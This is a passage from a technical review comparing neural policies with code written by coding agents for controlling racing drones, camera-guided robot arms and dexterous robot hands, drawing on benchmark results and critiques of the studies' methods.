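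In the second experiment, which matters most for programs, the loss looks more like a search gap than a representation gap. Both policies were neural networks, a good policy class, but one still failed because it was trained toward the wrong goal. Song and colleagues instead write that splitting the task into planning and control limits the behaviour a controller can express, which would be a representation gap.

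The experiments did not test MPC with the gate-progress objective, which Song and colleagues say classic optimal control can't optimise. *Agile Robotics* (2024) likewise attributes the split to optimal control's need for a smooth loss function. The experiments therefore show that a bad objective can severely harm a network's performance, but they don't show that MPC would perform well with a better one.

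Gate progress is also only a proxy for lap time. It rewards each reduction in distance to the next gate, so the rewards for a completed lap add up to about the same total whether the lap takes 5 seconds or 50. A faster lap scores higher mainly because the discount factor reduces the value of later rewards. The important difference from the engineered objectives may be that gate progress doesn't penalise the drone for leaving a planned line.

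### Giving MPC more freedom

*MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) replaced the strong pull towards the path with a tunnel that is wide between gates and narrows to fit through each one. Inside the tunnel, the controller can choose almost any route, including shortcuts past the corners of gates. This also cut the number of settings to tune from 18 to 8 on the seven-gate track.

An automated search tuned those settings for lap time over 600 simulated trials of three laps each. It scored each trial by its average lap time plus a penalty whenever the MPC solver failed. Krinner and colleagues also improved the drone model by fitting simple polynomials to the forces measured in real flights.

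*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combined MPC with a network. The network takes the drone's motion and the next two gates as input and sets the weights in the MPC's cost function. MPC then uses its physics model to compute the command. The solver is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter the command. RL can therefore train the network through the solver, using almost the same gate-progress reward as Song and colleagues. This is close to the missing combination.

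These are the results of real flights on the Split-S track:

| Study | Controller | Lap time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krinner and colleagues | Older contouring control, tuned for lap time | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| Krinner and colleagues | Tunnel | 5.41 s | 100% |
| Krinner and colleagues | Tunnel and improved drone model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Song and colleagues | Neural policy | 5.35 s | 85% |
| Romero and colleagues | MPC with learned costs | 5.40 s | 87.5% |
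| Romero and colleagues | Neural policy | 5.39 s | 85.7% |

The older contouring controller and the tunnel version were tuned by the same automated method, so tuning for lap time was not enough on its own. Most of the improvement came from the tunnel, while the better drone model saved only another 0.03 seconds in real flight. This supports Song and colleagues' argument about objectives but weakens their case against optimal control, because most of MPC's disadvantage disappeared once it no longer had to stay close to a line.

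The reliability figures are less certain. The tunnel controller flew 30 laps without a crash, but its true crash rate could still be as high as about 10%. Krinner and colleagues also appear to have reused the 2023 figures for the neural policy instead of flying it again. The success rates that Romero and colleagues report would fit seven successes in eight flights for one controller and six in seven for the other, so they give no reason to prefer either.

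In simulation, learned costs made a larger difference when conditions changed. Romero and colleagues simulated a gust that pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight. The combined controller completed 83% of the runs, the plain network 6.5% and a standard tracking MPC none. The combined controller also coped better with changes in the drone's mass and inertia. But the plain network had trained without wind and with fixed physics, and randomising those conditions in training might have closed much of the gap.

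The combined controller took 11.5 hours to train and 13.5 milliseconds to compute each command, compared with 21 minutes and 0.5 milliseconds for the plain network. It looked only two steps ahead to stay within its 20-millisecond limit, so most of the longer-range planning must come from the learned weights. It is a hybrid policy because people can read its physics model but not its racing strategy.

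### Races with onboard sensors

Unlike the drones in these laboratory flights, Swift (Kaufmann et al., *Nature*, 2023) had to find its own position from onboard cameras when it raced human champions in 2022. According to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), this was the first time an autonomous drone had outperformed a professional using only onboard perception. Swift's developers had, however, used motion capture to train part of its perception system. Its neural policy chose the total thrust and the drone's rotation speeds, as a human pilot does with the sticks, and it reached about 22 m/s.

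The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 banned motion capture at every stage and gave each team the same drone, with one forward-facing camera and inertial sensors. A team from Delft University of Technology won the time trial and the knockout against humans. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system, which flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). In the published knockout results, the best time by any other competitor was 19.14 seconds. None of the three champions that the Delft drone faced recorded a time against it, and the drone did not record a time in the final either.

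MonoRace's neural policy has only about 10,000 weights and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Much of the rest is conventional code. A second network marks the gates in the camera image, then hand-written software finds their corners, calculates the drone's position and combines it with the inertial readings. MonoRace's success is therefore evidence for using learning in the control layer, but it is much weaker evidence against using programs in the other layers.

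The team's fastest policy started from a slower one that was rewarded for progress at each step, but its own training gave positive reward only for passing gates. The progress reward therefore isn't essential, at least once a policy can already fly the course.

Learned control also had familiar problems. An early policy chattered much as a decision tree does, switching the motors between minimum and maximum so often that they overheated, and the team added a penalty for abrupt changes. The policy that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights and crashed in the other two, when hard turns overloaded the accelerometer and the drone lost track of its position. Those crashes are part of the interface gap and could have happened to any controller that flew as hard.

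*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival system with a separate planning module. The system reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, much slower than MonoRace, but still made the podium in several categories. The teams also used different vision software, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

A human won the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026. The pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from TII Racing were tied at four races each when the drone hit a gate in the last race, Fast Company Middle East reported. TII Racing had set the fastest lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. The press accounts don't explain how the drone's controller worked, so the result is better evidence about humans and machines than about networks and programs. The MonoRace victory came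 before this championship, but headlines from October 2026, such as DeGeurin's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, might make it seem more recent because they followed the publication of the MonoRace study in *Science Robotics*, 18 months after the race.

Speed matters less when the course is unfamiliar. In the 2026 AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the defence company Anduril and entered by about 3,000 teams, competitors did not know exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes a Czech team whose drone found one gate, flew through it carefully and only then looked for the next. Another team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team came ninth in the semi-final and qualified for the final.

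### What remains of the handicap

On the Split-S track, MPC's lap times were at least 8% slower than reinforcement learning's in 2023 but only 0.6% slower in 2024, when MPC also had the better success rate. MPC is a program only in the broad sense, but people can inspect the controller's parts: a physics model, a tunnel and eight tuned settings. An engineer can make the drone fly more cautiously by narrowing the tunnel, without retuning anything else.

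The tunnel controller's remaining disadvantages are mostly the computing and labour it requires. It solved an optimisation problem 100 times a second on a desktop computer and sent the commands by radio, while the MonoRace policy ran on a small chip in the drone's flight controller. Krinner and colleagues say their method takes considerably more engineering than RL, partly because people must handle solver failures and compensate for delays. It also takes longer to tune, needs accurate gate positions and still requires a line through the gates as the centre of its tunnel.

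The controller's safety guarantee is weaker than its perfect record suggests. Krinner and colleagues proved that the controller always keeps the drone inside a tunnel with hard walls if the model is accurate. In flight they used soft walls, which the drone can cross at a penalty, because hard walls can leave the solver with no solution when the real drone departs from the model.

Engineers were still developing this kind of controller in 2026. *LOONG* (2026) uses contouring MPC for fast flight among obstacles. It applies strict safety limits only to the first part of each plan, because applying them to the whole plan would slow the drone whenever the free space ahead narrowed.

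## What limits a program that must act from camera images?

The distilled HalfCheetah trees received 17 exact numbers from a simulator, and the fastest drone controllers got their position from motion capture. A robot that works from cameras gets only images. A 640 by 480 colour image contains 921,600 values, none of which directly gives the position of a cup. Before a program can apply a rule such as "move to 10 cm above the cup", another function has to compute the cup's position from the pixels, and the program can use only what that function returns. In experiments from 2026, this step caused many failures, and so did poor decisions in the code about what to look for and how to grasp it.

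### From pixels to a position

In CaP-X, the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, a program can find an object in four steps:

1. The segmentation network, SAM 3, returns a mask, the set of pixels that it matches to the object's name.
2. A depth camera supplies the distance z to the surface at each of those pixels.
3. A few lines of geometry turn each pixel into a point in space.
4. Another function fits a box around the points and returns its centre, size and rotation.

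The geometry in step 3 is

$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,z}{f}$$

where u and v are the pixel's coordinates, c_x and c_y mark the centre of the image, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The grasp network also works from the depth data and the mask.

A program that acts from camera images can use only the information its code extracts from them. In one CaP-X task, a green cube sits on top of the red cube that the robot has to move. Models given only a short instruction, with no description of the scene, never wrote code to check how the cubes were arranged, so their programs failed, even though the available functions could have returned each cube's height.

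### How a localisation error becomes a failed grasp

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a 5 cm cube whose top is 80 cm away, with a focal length of 600 pixels. The cube's centre appears 240 pixels to the right of the image centre, so it is 240 × 80 / 600 = 32 cm to the right of the camera. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1.5 cm of room on each side of the cube, which is about 11 pixels at this distance.

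Suppose the vision network places the centre 22 pixels too far to the right. That point is just past the edge of the cube, so the depth camera measures the distance to the table, which is 85 cm. The program computes x = 262 × 85 / 600 = 37.1 cm, which is 5 cm off, and it also aims 5 cm too low. The gripper comes down with its left finger on top of the cube. The grasp fails even though every line of the program is correct. If the program doesn't check the result, it closes the gripper, lifts it empty and continues to the placing step.

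Errors can also be much larger. In one simulated trial by Fu and colleagues, the grasp network proposed gripping a red cube at a point close to the robot's base, about 65 cm from where another function had located the cube. The first program used this grasp without checking it. The coding agent then added a rule that rejects any grasp within 20 cm of the base, which would prevent the same accident but would not catch the 5 cm error above.

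Some hybrid policies hand the last few centimetres to a VLA, which can absorb depth errors of this kind.

### What happens when exact sensing is taken away

Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models, all released by the end of 2025, on seven simulated tasks that ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials per task in each of these settings:

| Setting | Perception | Functions available | Feedback during the attempt |
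|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact simulator state | High-level | None |
| S2 | Cameras | High-level | None |
| S3 | Cameras | Low-level, with usage examples | None |
| S4 | Cameras | Low-level, without examples | None |
| M1 | Cameras | High-level | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | Cameras | High-level | The same, plus camera images |
| M3 | Cameras | High-level | The same as M1, plus a text description of the scene and what changed |
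| M4 | Cameras | Low-level, with usage examples | The same as M3 |

A high-level function might return a complete grasp for a named object. With low-level functions, the program has to call SAM 3, convert the pixels and solve for the joint angles itself.

Seven of the researchers wrote the human programs used for comparison and debugged them until they were reliable. These programs averaged 88.5% success with no feedback from a language model. Cube lifting and stacking took less than a day each to program, while peg insertion and two-arm handover took two to three weeks each. The models had only one attempt at each program in S1 to S4, so their first attempts were compared with programs that people had already debugged.

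Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1, and no model matched the human programs in S4. Fu and colleagues show the averages only in a chart, but they give figures for some individual tasks. When a mobile robot had to pick up a soda can from the floor, programs written in the S3 setting succeeded in 32% of 25 trials, compared with 72% for the human program. The S3 programs often tilted the camera too early and never found the can, or knocked it over and could not recover.

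High-level functions, however, limit what a program can do when perception fails. For a wiping task, models given low-level functions wrote code that prompted one network for a point on the "brown spill", passed the point to SAM 3, and tried the phrases "stain" and "brown liquid" if that failed. A high-level function that returns a single answer does not allow these fallbacks.

Text feedback helped most models, but raw camera images (M2) lowered success below the level in M1. Text descriptions of what had changed (M3) worked better than either. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because models rarely train on code and images of physical work together. That may be right, but M3 changed more than the format of the feedback. Its descriptions also stated whether the task was complete, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models, wrote all of them, so the weaker models got help from a stronger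 one. The finding may also be out of date, since later models have done well with raw images.

Fu and colleagues' full agent combined text descriptions, nine reusable helper functions and drafts from three models. With low-level functions, it averaged 68% over the seven tasks. It scored between 89% and 100% on the four tasks with cubes or spills, 74% on lifting an object with two arms, 20% on handover and 0% on inserting a peg.

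### Perception errors and coding errors

The drop in success from S1 to S2 probably overstates how much perception contributes to the interface gap. First-draft programs often have no checks, and a program that takes a second look at the scene is less likely to fail because of a bad measurement.

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues kept perception the same and improved only the programming. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, to write better robot programs. During training the programs received exact positions, because camera noise would have penalised correct programs. In testing they had to use the cameras:

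| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Cube stacking, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wiping a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Cube lifting, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Cube stacking, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

In simulated lifting, the untrained model failed in 75% of trials, and better code with the same cameras could have prevented nearly all of those failures. One of its stacking programs moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red cube.

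The human-written program for stacking cubes still failed in 27% of the simulated trials. The full agent stacked the cubes in 98% of trials, so the cameras don't make that failure rate unavoidable. The agent probably did better in large part because it could look again after a failed grasp.

*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed localisation error by giving its programs exact object positions from the simulator. A vision-language model also rewrote the code every 50 steps using new images. All 778 pieces of code compiled, yet the robot completed only 20 of 57 tasks. In 55 of 75 pick-and-place attempts, the gripper closed at the object at least once and failed to lift it, and the robot recovered in only 15 of those 55. The exact position of a pudding box, for example, doesn't specify how low the gripper must go before it closes.

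Without the rewriting, the robot completed 2 of the 57 tasks. Naouali and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the repeated looking and rewriting. But each example in their prompt covers a single phase of a task, such as closing the gripper. If the single-program version used the same prompt, one well-planned program could complete more than 2 of the 57 tasks.

### Without depth or specialist networks

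*CodeActionBench*, published in September 2026, takes away the depth camera, the segmentation network and the grasp network. A simulated two-armed robot has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, and the agent has to estimate positions from their colour images.

One method is triangulation. The agent moves a wrist camera a known distance b, finds the same point in the images from before and after the move, and measures how many pixels d it has shifted. For a sideways move, the distance to the point is

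$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

When a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels moves 5 cm, a point 30 cm away shifts by 50 pixels in the image. If the agent measures 46 pixels instead, it places the point 32.6 cm away, an error of 2.6 cm. In the block-stacking task, the benchmark's analysis counts a block as reached only if the gripper comes within 2 cm of a reference position taken from successful expert runs.

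The study tested nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each made three attempts at each of 25 tasks, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had the highest success rate, 73.3%, and solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 came next with 49.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 2.7%. Every attempt at a task used the same fixed scene, so these rates don't measure how well the agents would handle new arrangements.

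The 491 failed attempts first went wrong at these stages:

| First confirmed problem | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmed arrival at the right place | 280 | 57% |
| No confirmed control of the object | 77 | 16% |
| Arrived, but did not achieve the required result or later undid it | 122 | 25% |
| Only the final gripper position was wrong, or the cause was unclear | 12 | 2% |

The pattern of failures changes as agents improve. The three strongest combinations had no confirmed arrival in 38 of their 99 failures, compared with 242 of 392 for the other six. When the strong agents failed, they had more often reached the right place and then dropped the object or put it down badly.

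Crashes explain little of the loss, since only between 0.5% and 9% of submitted programs ended in an error, depending on the model. The robot's motion functions were also good enough, because scripts the researchers wrote with the same functions and exact scene information solved all 25 tasks within the limits. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the agents interpreted the images and what they decided to do. The benchmark can't separate these two causes. According to its analysis, a failure to reach an object doesn't prove a perception error, because the agent may have located the object correctly and planned badly.

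An agent must also judge from images when it has finished. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failures, and Claude Opus 5, in its better configuration, did so in 13 of 38.

Looking at camera images and reasoning about them takes time. A typical attempt by GPT-6 Astra lasted eight minutes, during which the robot moved for about 33 simulated seconds. A frozen program would avoid most of the delay, but it would need its own code for measuring the scene.

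### Code against VLAs on LIBERO-PRO

A VLA takes in the image directly, so it can in principle use visual details that no function reports. LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO tabletop tasks, tests whether VLAs find the objects or mostly repeat what they did in training. Fu and colleagues compared their agent with three VLAs on 30 of its tasks, with 50 trials of each. Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, almost never succeeded. These are the average success rates of the third, π0.5, and of the agent:

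| Group of tasks | Objects swapped: π0.5 | Objects swapped: code | Instruction changed: π0.5 | Instruction changed: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 17% | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Different goals | 38% | 26% | 0% | 17% |
| Different positions | 20% | 12% | 1% | 14% |

The averages don't show how differently the two methods fail. With the objects swapped, π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on 7 of the 30 tasks and never on 18. The agent never exceeded 66% on any task, but it failed completely on only three and scored higher than π0.5 on 19. This may be because π0.5 largely repeated the motions it had learned, which still worked after some of the swaps but were nearly always wrong when the instruction named a different object.

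Most of the agent's failures came from the functions it called. When a program used SAM 3 to find the "alphabet soup can", the network often marked a can of tomato sauce instead. With the objects swapped, the agent completed that task in 2% of trials. Many of the proposed grasps were angled because the camera was not pointed straight down and objects partly hid one another. The motion planner did not account for obstacles, so the arm knocked over neighbouring objects.

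VLAs still do better when the changes are milder. Naouali and colleagues reworded "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" as "put the butter in the basket", and did the same for five other objects. The average score of VLA-0, a VLA trained on the original wording, fell from 97% to 75%, and its score on the butter task fell from 96% to zero. Their code-writing system scored 40% with either wording, even though it had exact object positions.

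### Objects without a compact description

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid object, while a towel modelled as a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200. The box-fitting function in CaP-X returns a centre, three lengths and a rotation, which is enough for stacking cubes but doesn't show where a shirt's sleeves are. A program that needs only a towel's corners can still fold it if somebody supplies a reliable way to find them.

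The difficulty depends on the task as much as the object. A spill has no fixed shape, but the human-written program and Fu and colleagues' full agent both wiped it up in all 100 simulated trials because a mask already shows where to wipe. Fu and colleagues credit VLAs with impressive results on folding shirts, but neither their own seven main tasks nor the 25 in CodeActionBench include cloth or rope, so results on those tasks don't show how much performance programs lose on these materials.

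Transparent objects cause errors earlier, at the depth camera, because many depth cameras give no reading for clear glass or measure the surface behind it. One of the helper functions in CaP-X discards pixels without a valid depth, so the program might get hardly any points for a drinking glass. If the camera measures the table through the glass, the program makes the same error as in the cube example, even with a perfect mask. Triangulation doesn't use the depth camera, but it requires finding the same point in two images, and reflections on glass shift as the camera moves.

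If another object hides the target completely, neither a program nor a neural policy can extract its position from the image. A program can at least record where it has searched. In a demonstration by Fu and colleagues, a real robot had to find a lime under one of three upturned cups, and their agent searched the cups one after another. In another, the agent had to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a tower with the yellow one above it. The agent received a text description of the scene that included this problem, and it wrote a program to take the tower apart first. These were single demonstrations, so they give no success rate.

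### Can people still interpret a program that calls a vision network?

People can only partly interpret such a program, because they can follow what it does with a mask but can't tell from the code which pixels the mask will contain. On LIBERO-PRO, when a program requested the "alphabet soup can", the robot was often about to pick up tomato sauce. A readable name can make the code seem more trustworthy than it is, since anyone reading that request would assume the robot was about to pick up soup.

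Engineers keep some of the benefits of programs. They can inspect the mask, the computed position and the proposed grasp to see which was wrong, whereas a VLA has no such intermediate results. They can also replace the segmentation network without changing the rest of the program. A proof about the program has to be conditional, though. It might show that the fingers clear the cube whenever the reported position is within 1.5 cm of the true one, but only testing can show how often the network is that accurate.

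Programs can also check the network's output, and the best checks use a different source of information. One program in CaP-X checked a lift by running SAM 3 again to find the red cube and testing whether its average height exceeded 15 cm. If SAM 3 marks the wrong object, this check measures the wrong object's height. The gap between the gripper's closed fingers provides evidence that doesn't depend on the camera, and touch sensors can add more.

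A program can also work without a segmentation network. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm a wrist camera and let Qwen3.8-27B write conventional vision code based on colour thresholds and depth. Qwen3.8-27B is a vision-language model small enough to run on a workstation. The agent received written procedures for a few toys and had to adapt them to others. It completed 30 of 45 trials without human help.

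Several failures were errors of perception. In one trial, the agent mistook a rectangular hole for the square one and pushed a cube into it with increasing force until the arm's protective stop triggered. It had measured the clearance in nine ways but never checked whether it had the right hole. In two other trials, it judged a standing prism to be lying on its side. Talwar and colleagues think deep learning methods might prevent such mistakes, but using them would bring back a network that nobody can read.

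The system wasn't fully readable, because the vision-language model still interpreted the images. A frozen program built from its scripts would be fully readable, but it would recognise a cup mainly by its colour, and someone might have to measure the colours again whenever the lighting changed.

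## Can programs control dexterous hands and sustained contact?

In simulation, programs can control dexterous hands well enough to compete with trained policies. By November 2026, frozen programs written by coding agents had higher average success rates than trained policies on two benchmarks for multi-fingered hands. Trained policies still did better on some tasks that seem to depend on force and slip. On real robots, programs using a force sensor have opened doors and peeled cucumbers, but the study that reports this didn't test a trained policy on the same tasks.

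### Why hands and contact are hard

A simple gripper can only open and close. The hands in Bench2Dex, the benchmark that Ruan and colleagues used, have between 6 and 22 driven joints, and a robot with two seven-joint arms and two 22-joint hands has 58 joints to control at once. In *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training such hands to the number of joints and the need to coordinate them.

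Cameras also show little of what happens during contact. The fingers block the view, and a firm grasp can look the same as a loose one. Suppose two fingers hold a bottle of mass m from opposite sides, each pressing with force N. The bottle stays in place only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 0.5 kg bottle and μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.3, each finger needs 8.2 newtons, although the camera image has hardly changed.

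Mistakes also develop quickly. A robot that receives 30 commands a second waits 33 milliseconds between them, and a bottle that slips free falls 5 mm in that time. If a fingertip moves at 10 cm/s and each millimetre of pressing adds 10 newtons, the force rises from 0 to 10 newtons in 10 milliseconds, less than a third of the time between commands.

### How PyRUA-Dex develops a program

PyRUA-Dex, the system of Ruan and colleagues, develops a separate program for each task in simulation. Each program first measures the scene, then runs one function per stage, such as grasping a screwdriver or putting it in a box. Each function checks its own result. If a stage fails, the program can go on to the other stages and retry the failed one while it has steps left.

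The programs rarely need to set individual finger joints, because a library of primitives does this. The library groups each hand's joints by whether they bend, curl or spread a finger, and calculates which object widths each set of fingers can hold. A program can request a grasp for an object of a measured width, and the library selects the fingers.

A program checks a grasp by reading the fingertip sensors and the joint lag, the difference between a joint's commanded and actual position. The lag grows when an object blocks a finger.

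Development starts with exploration:

1. Eight coding agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, work on the task in parallel. Each can return its simulator to an earlier point up to eight times, so it can retry a late stage without repeating the early ones.
2. The agents share a memory of what worked, so the others can build on a stage that one of them has solved.
3. Each agent writes a program, and the promising ones run on eight new layouts without the agent's help.
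4. Another agent selects the best program or combines the best function for each stage.

A single agent then refines the result. Ruan and colleagues write a program's success rate as

$$\text{SR} = s \prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where r_k is the share of runs that complete stage k among those that completed all the earlier stages, and s is the share of runs with every stage complete that also meet the task's final conditions. If s is 1 and each of five stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 33% of the time.

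The formula also shows which stage to repair first. If four stages succeed 95% of the time and one succeeds 40% of the time, the task again succeeds 33% of the time. Making one of the strong stages perfect would raise this to only 34%, but improving the weak stage to 50% would raise it to 41%. The agent therefore measures every stage over many layouts and works on the least reliable one. It can use up to 1,500 layouts, and its new program replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on 32 layouts that no agent has seen.

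Refinement raised average success on Bench2Dex from 44.6% to 60.6%. Many of the failures it repaired were simple. In 59% of the failed runs that Ruan and colleagues analysed, one stage failed once and all the later functions then exited immediately. Only 2% ran out of steps.

The explored programs therefore had a search gap of at least 16 percentage points. Without refinement, they would have been 14 points behind the best trained policy.

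### A narrow lead on Bench2Dex

Bench2Dex has 26 two-handed tasks, including serving soup, loading a microwave and playing a melody on the piano. Ruan and colleagues compared their programs with the 12 trained policies that had complete results on its leaderboard on 19 November 2026. The best of these policies, ME-Dex 1.5, uses vision and touch and has a separately tuned network for each task.

| Measure | Frozen programs | ME-Dex 1.5 |
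|---|---|---|
| Success, standard layouts | 60.8% | 65.3% |
| Success, changes that leave the correct action the same | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Success, changes that alter the correct action | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Success, both kinds of change | 61.5% | 56.1% |
| Average success | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| Average share of stages completed | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Efficiency (expert's steps divided by the policy's steps) | 0.859 | 0.979 |

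Changing the layout hardly affected the programs' success rate, probably because the programs measure the scene again in every episode. ME-Dex 1.5 did better on the standard layouts and was faster when it succeeded, so an engineer whose robot always works in the same layout would have reason to prefer it.

The two-point lead in average success also depends on the choice of tasks. The programs succeeded 99.5% of the time on the piano task, while no trained policy exceeded 32.0%. That task alone adds at least 2.6 points to the programs' average lead over ME-Dex 1.5. Without it, the trained policy would be slightly ahead. Playing a known melody requires accurate positions and timing, which are easy to specify in a program, so the result is weak evidence of how well programs handle slip.

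### The tasks where trained policies still win

The programs almost never succeeded on three of the 11 tasks where trained policies did better. They completed 2.5% of the frying pan episodes and none of the hand-to-hand pouring or jigsaw puzzle episodes.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that coding agents "write motion well and sustained contact poorly". They attribute the weakness to programs acting through explicit targets and thresholds, when sustained contact needs continuous control of force and slip. If they are right, this is a representation gap, at least for programs that act this way.

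However, force doesn't seem to explain all the failures. In the pouring task, the stage that no agent solved was returning the bottle afterwards. In the jigsaw task, no agent finished within the step limit. Refinement can do little for a stage that has never worked, so some of these losses may be search gaps.

Poor sensing may also contribute. The simulated fingertip sensors respond only to flat surfaces that face them squarely, so the programs relied mainly on joint lag. But the trained policies had no better sensors and still outperformed the programs on these tasks, so the sensors can't be the whole explanation.

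### DexJoCo and the assembly task

The second benchmark, from *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has 11 tasks for arms with 16-joint Allegro hands. During development, an agent learns only whether each attempt succeeded. With the objects, cameras, lighting and textures all randomised, Ruan and colleagues' programs succeeded in 81.0% of episodes, compared with 40.3% for π0.5, the best of the five trained policies published with the benchmark.

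Those five policies date from May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. *ME-Dex 1.0* (2026), an earlier version of the policy on Bench2Dex, reached 65.3% when only the objects were randomised, compared with 54.1% for π0.5. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several other new policies and adds results for its own frozen programs, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote.

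These are success rates with only the objects randomised. The last column takes the best trained policy for each task, and the best single policy for the average:

| Task | Ruan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking an iPad | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 99.3% | 100.0% | 42.0% |
| Pinching tongs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Watering a plant | 92.0% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
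| Taking a photograph | 66.7% | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Assembly | 34.0% | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 88.5% | 96.7% | 65.3% |

Ruan and colleagues reported that their programs beat every trained policy on every task. With the newer policies included, the programs lead on nine of the 11 tasks when only the objects are randomised. The team had not refined its program for the photograph task, one of the two where the programs are behind.

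Ruan and colleagues got their weakest results on assembly, which they cite as an example of poor contact control. But Huang and colleagues' programs succeeded in 72.0% of assembly episodes after 32 practice episodes, and in 96.0% after only 16 in a separate session. The session with less practice did better, which suggests that luck plays a large part in the search for programs. The 96.0% success rate also makes it hard to argue that programs in general can't do this task.

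Huang and colleagues also had better sensing, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from a better search. Their programs received depth images, while those of Ruan and colleagues had only colour images from uncalibrated cameras. When Huang and colleagues tested on another benchmark with two-armed robots, depth raised the average score from 13.8 to 31.1. Their agent also practised with only the objects randomised, as in the test, whereas Ruan and colleagues developed their programs under full randomisation.

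Programs can be brittle. Ruan and colleagues' program for clicking a mouse used a camera that exists only in the fully randomised setting. Without a rule to use a fixed camera instead, it would have scored zero in the easier setting.

DexJoCo is also small, and it scores each attempt only as a success or failure. *BiDex-100* (2026), a newer benchmark, has more than 100 two-handed tasks and gives partial credit for progress. Its published comparison covers seven VLAs.

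### From simulated hands to real ones

Ruan and colleagues also ran frozen programs on a real robot with two 22-joint hands. The programs stacked three cubes, opened a box by its fabric loop, wrote "Dex" with a brush and played the piano. Once the system had learned to play, each new piece typically took another 30 minutes to an hour of work.

The programs detect contact from joint lag, so they could miss a touch or detect one that never happened if a simulated finger responds differently from the real one. Ruan and colleagues therefore fitted the friction and inertia of all 44 finger joints to recordings of the real hands. This reduced the typical error in joint angle from 0.8–3.1 degrees to less than 0.2 degrees. They did not calibrate the stiffness of contacts or the scale of the simulated fingertip forces.

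After each round of development, they ran the program on the robot and corrected the simulation where the two differed. The final programs for six tasks completed 168 of 192 simulated test layouts. The hardest task was writing "Dex", which the program completed in 14 of 32 layouts. They demonstrated the programs on the real robot but did not measure success over repeated trials, so the success rate there is unknown.

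Programs that work reliably in simulation can fail on real robots. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen programs from ASPIRE, another coding-agent system, on two assembly tasks and a block pyramid. The programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 real ones, even though the agent had also refined them on the real robot. These tests used a simple gripper, and the programs might do even worse with a dexterous hand.

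### Frozen programs and online agents

Jia and colleagues' own system keeps the coding agent in charge while the robot works. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, requests images, writes and runs code, looks at the result and decides what to do next. On the same three tasks it succeeded in 23 of 25 real trials. These are its results on the more varied tasks, with time and cost averaged over successful trials:

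| Real task | Successes | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 | $16.62 |
| Turning six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 | $21.07 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 | $8.24 |
| Folding a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 50.8 | $24.14 |
| Folding a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 | $7.46 |

A faster version groups several actions between calls to the language model. It assembled the four pairs in all five trials, taking 7.6 minutes on average and costing $3.82. For throwing, the time fell to 3.6 minutes and the cost to $1.69, and it succeeded in four of five trials.

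The agent spends most of its time thinking. In one 48.6-minute assembly run, the robot moved for less than a quarter of the time. During insertion, the agent lowered the part a little, looked at a new image and adjusted. This works when the parts stay still between images, but it would be too slow to catch a slipping bottle. Throwing is different because the code has to coordinate the arm's swing with the opening of the gripper.

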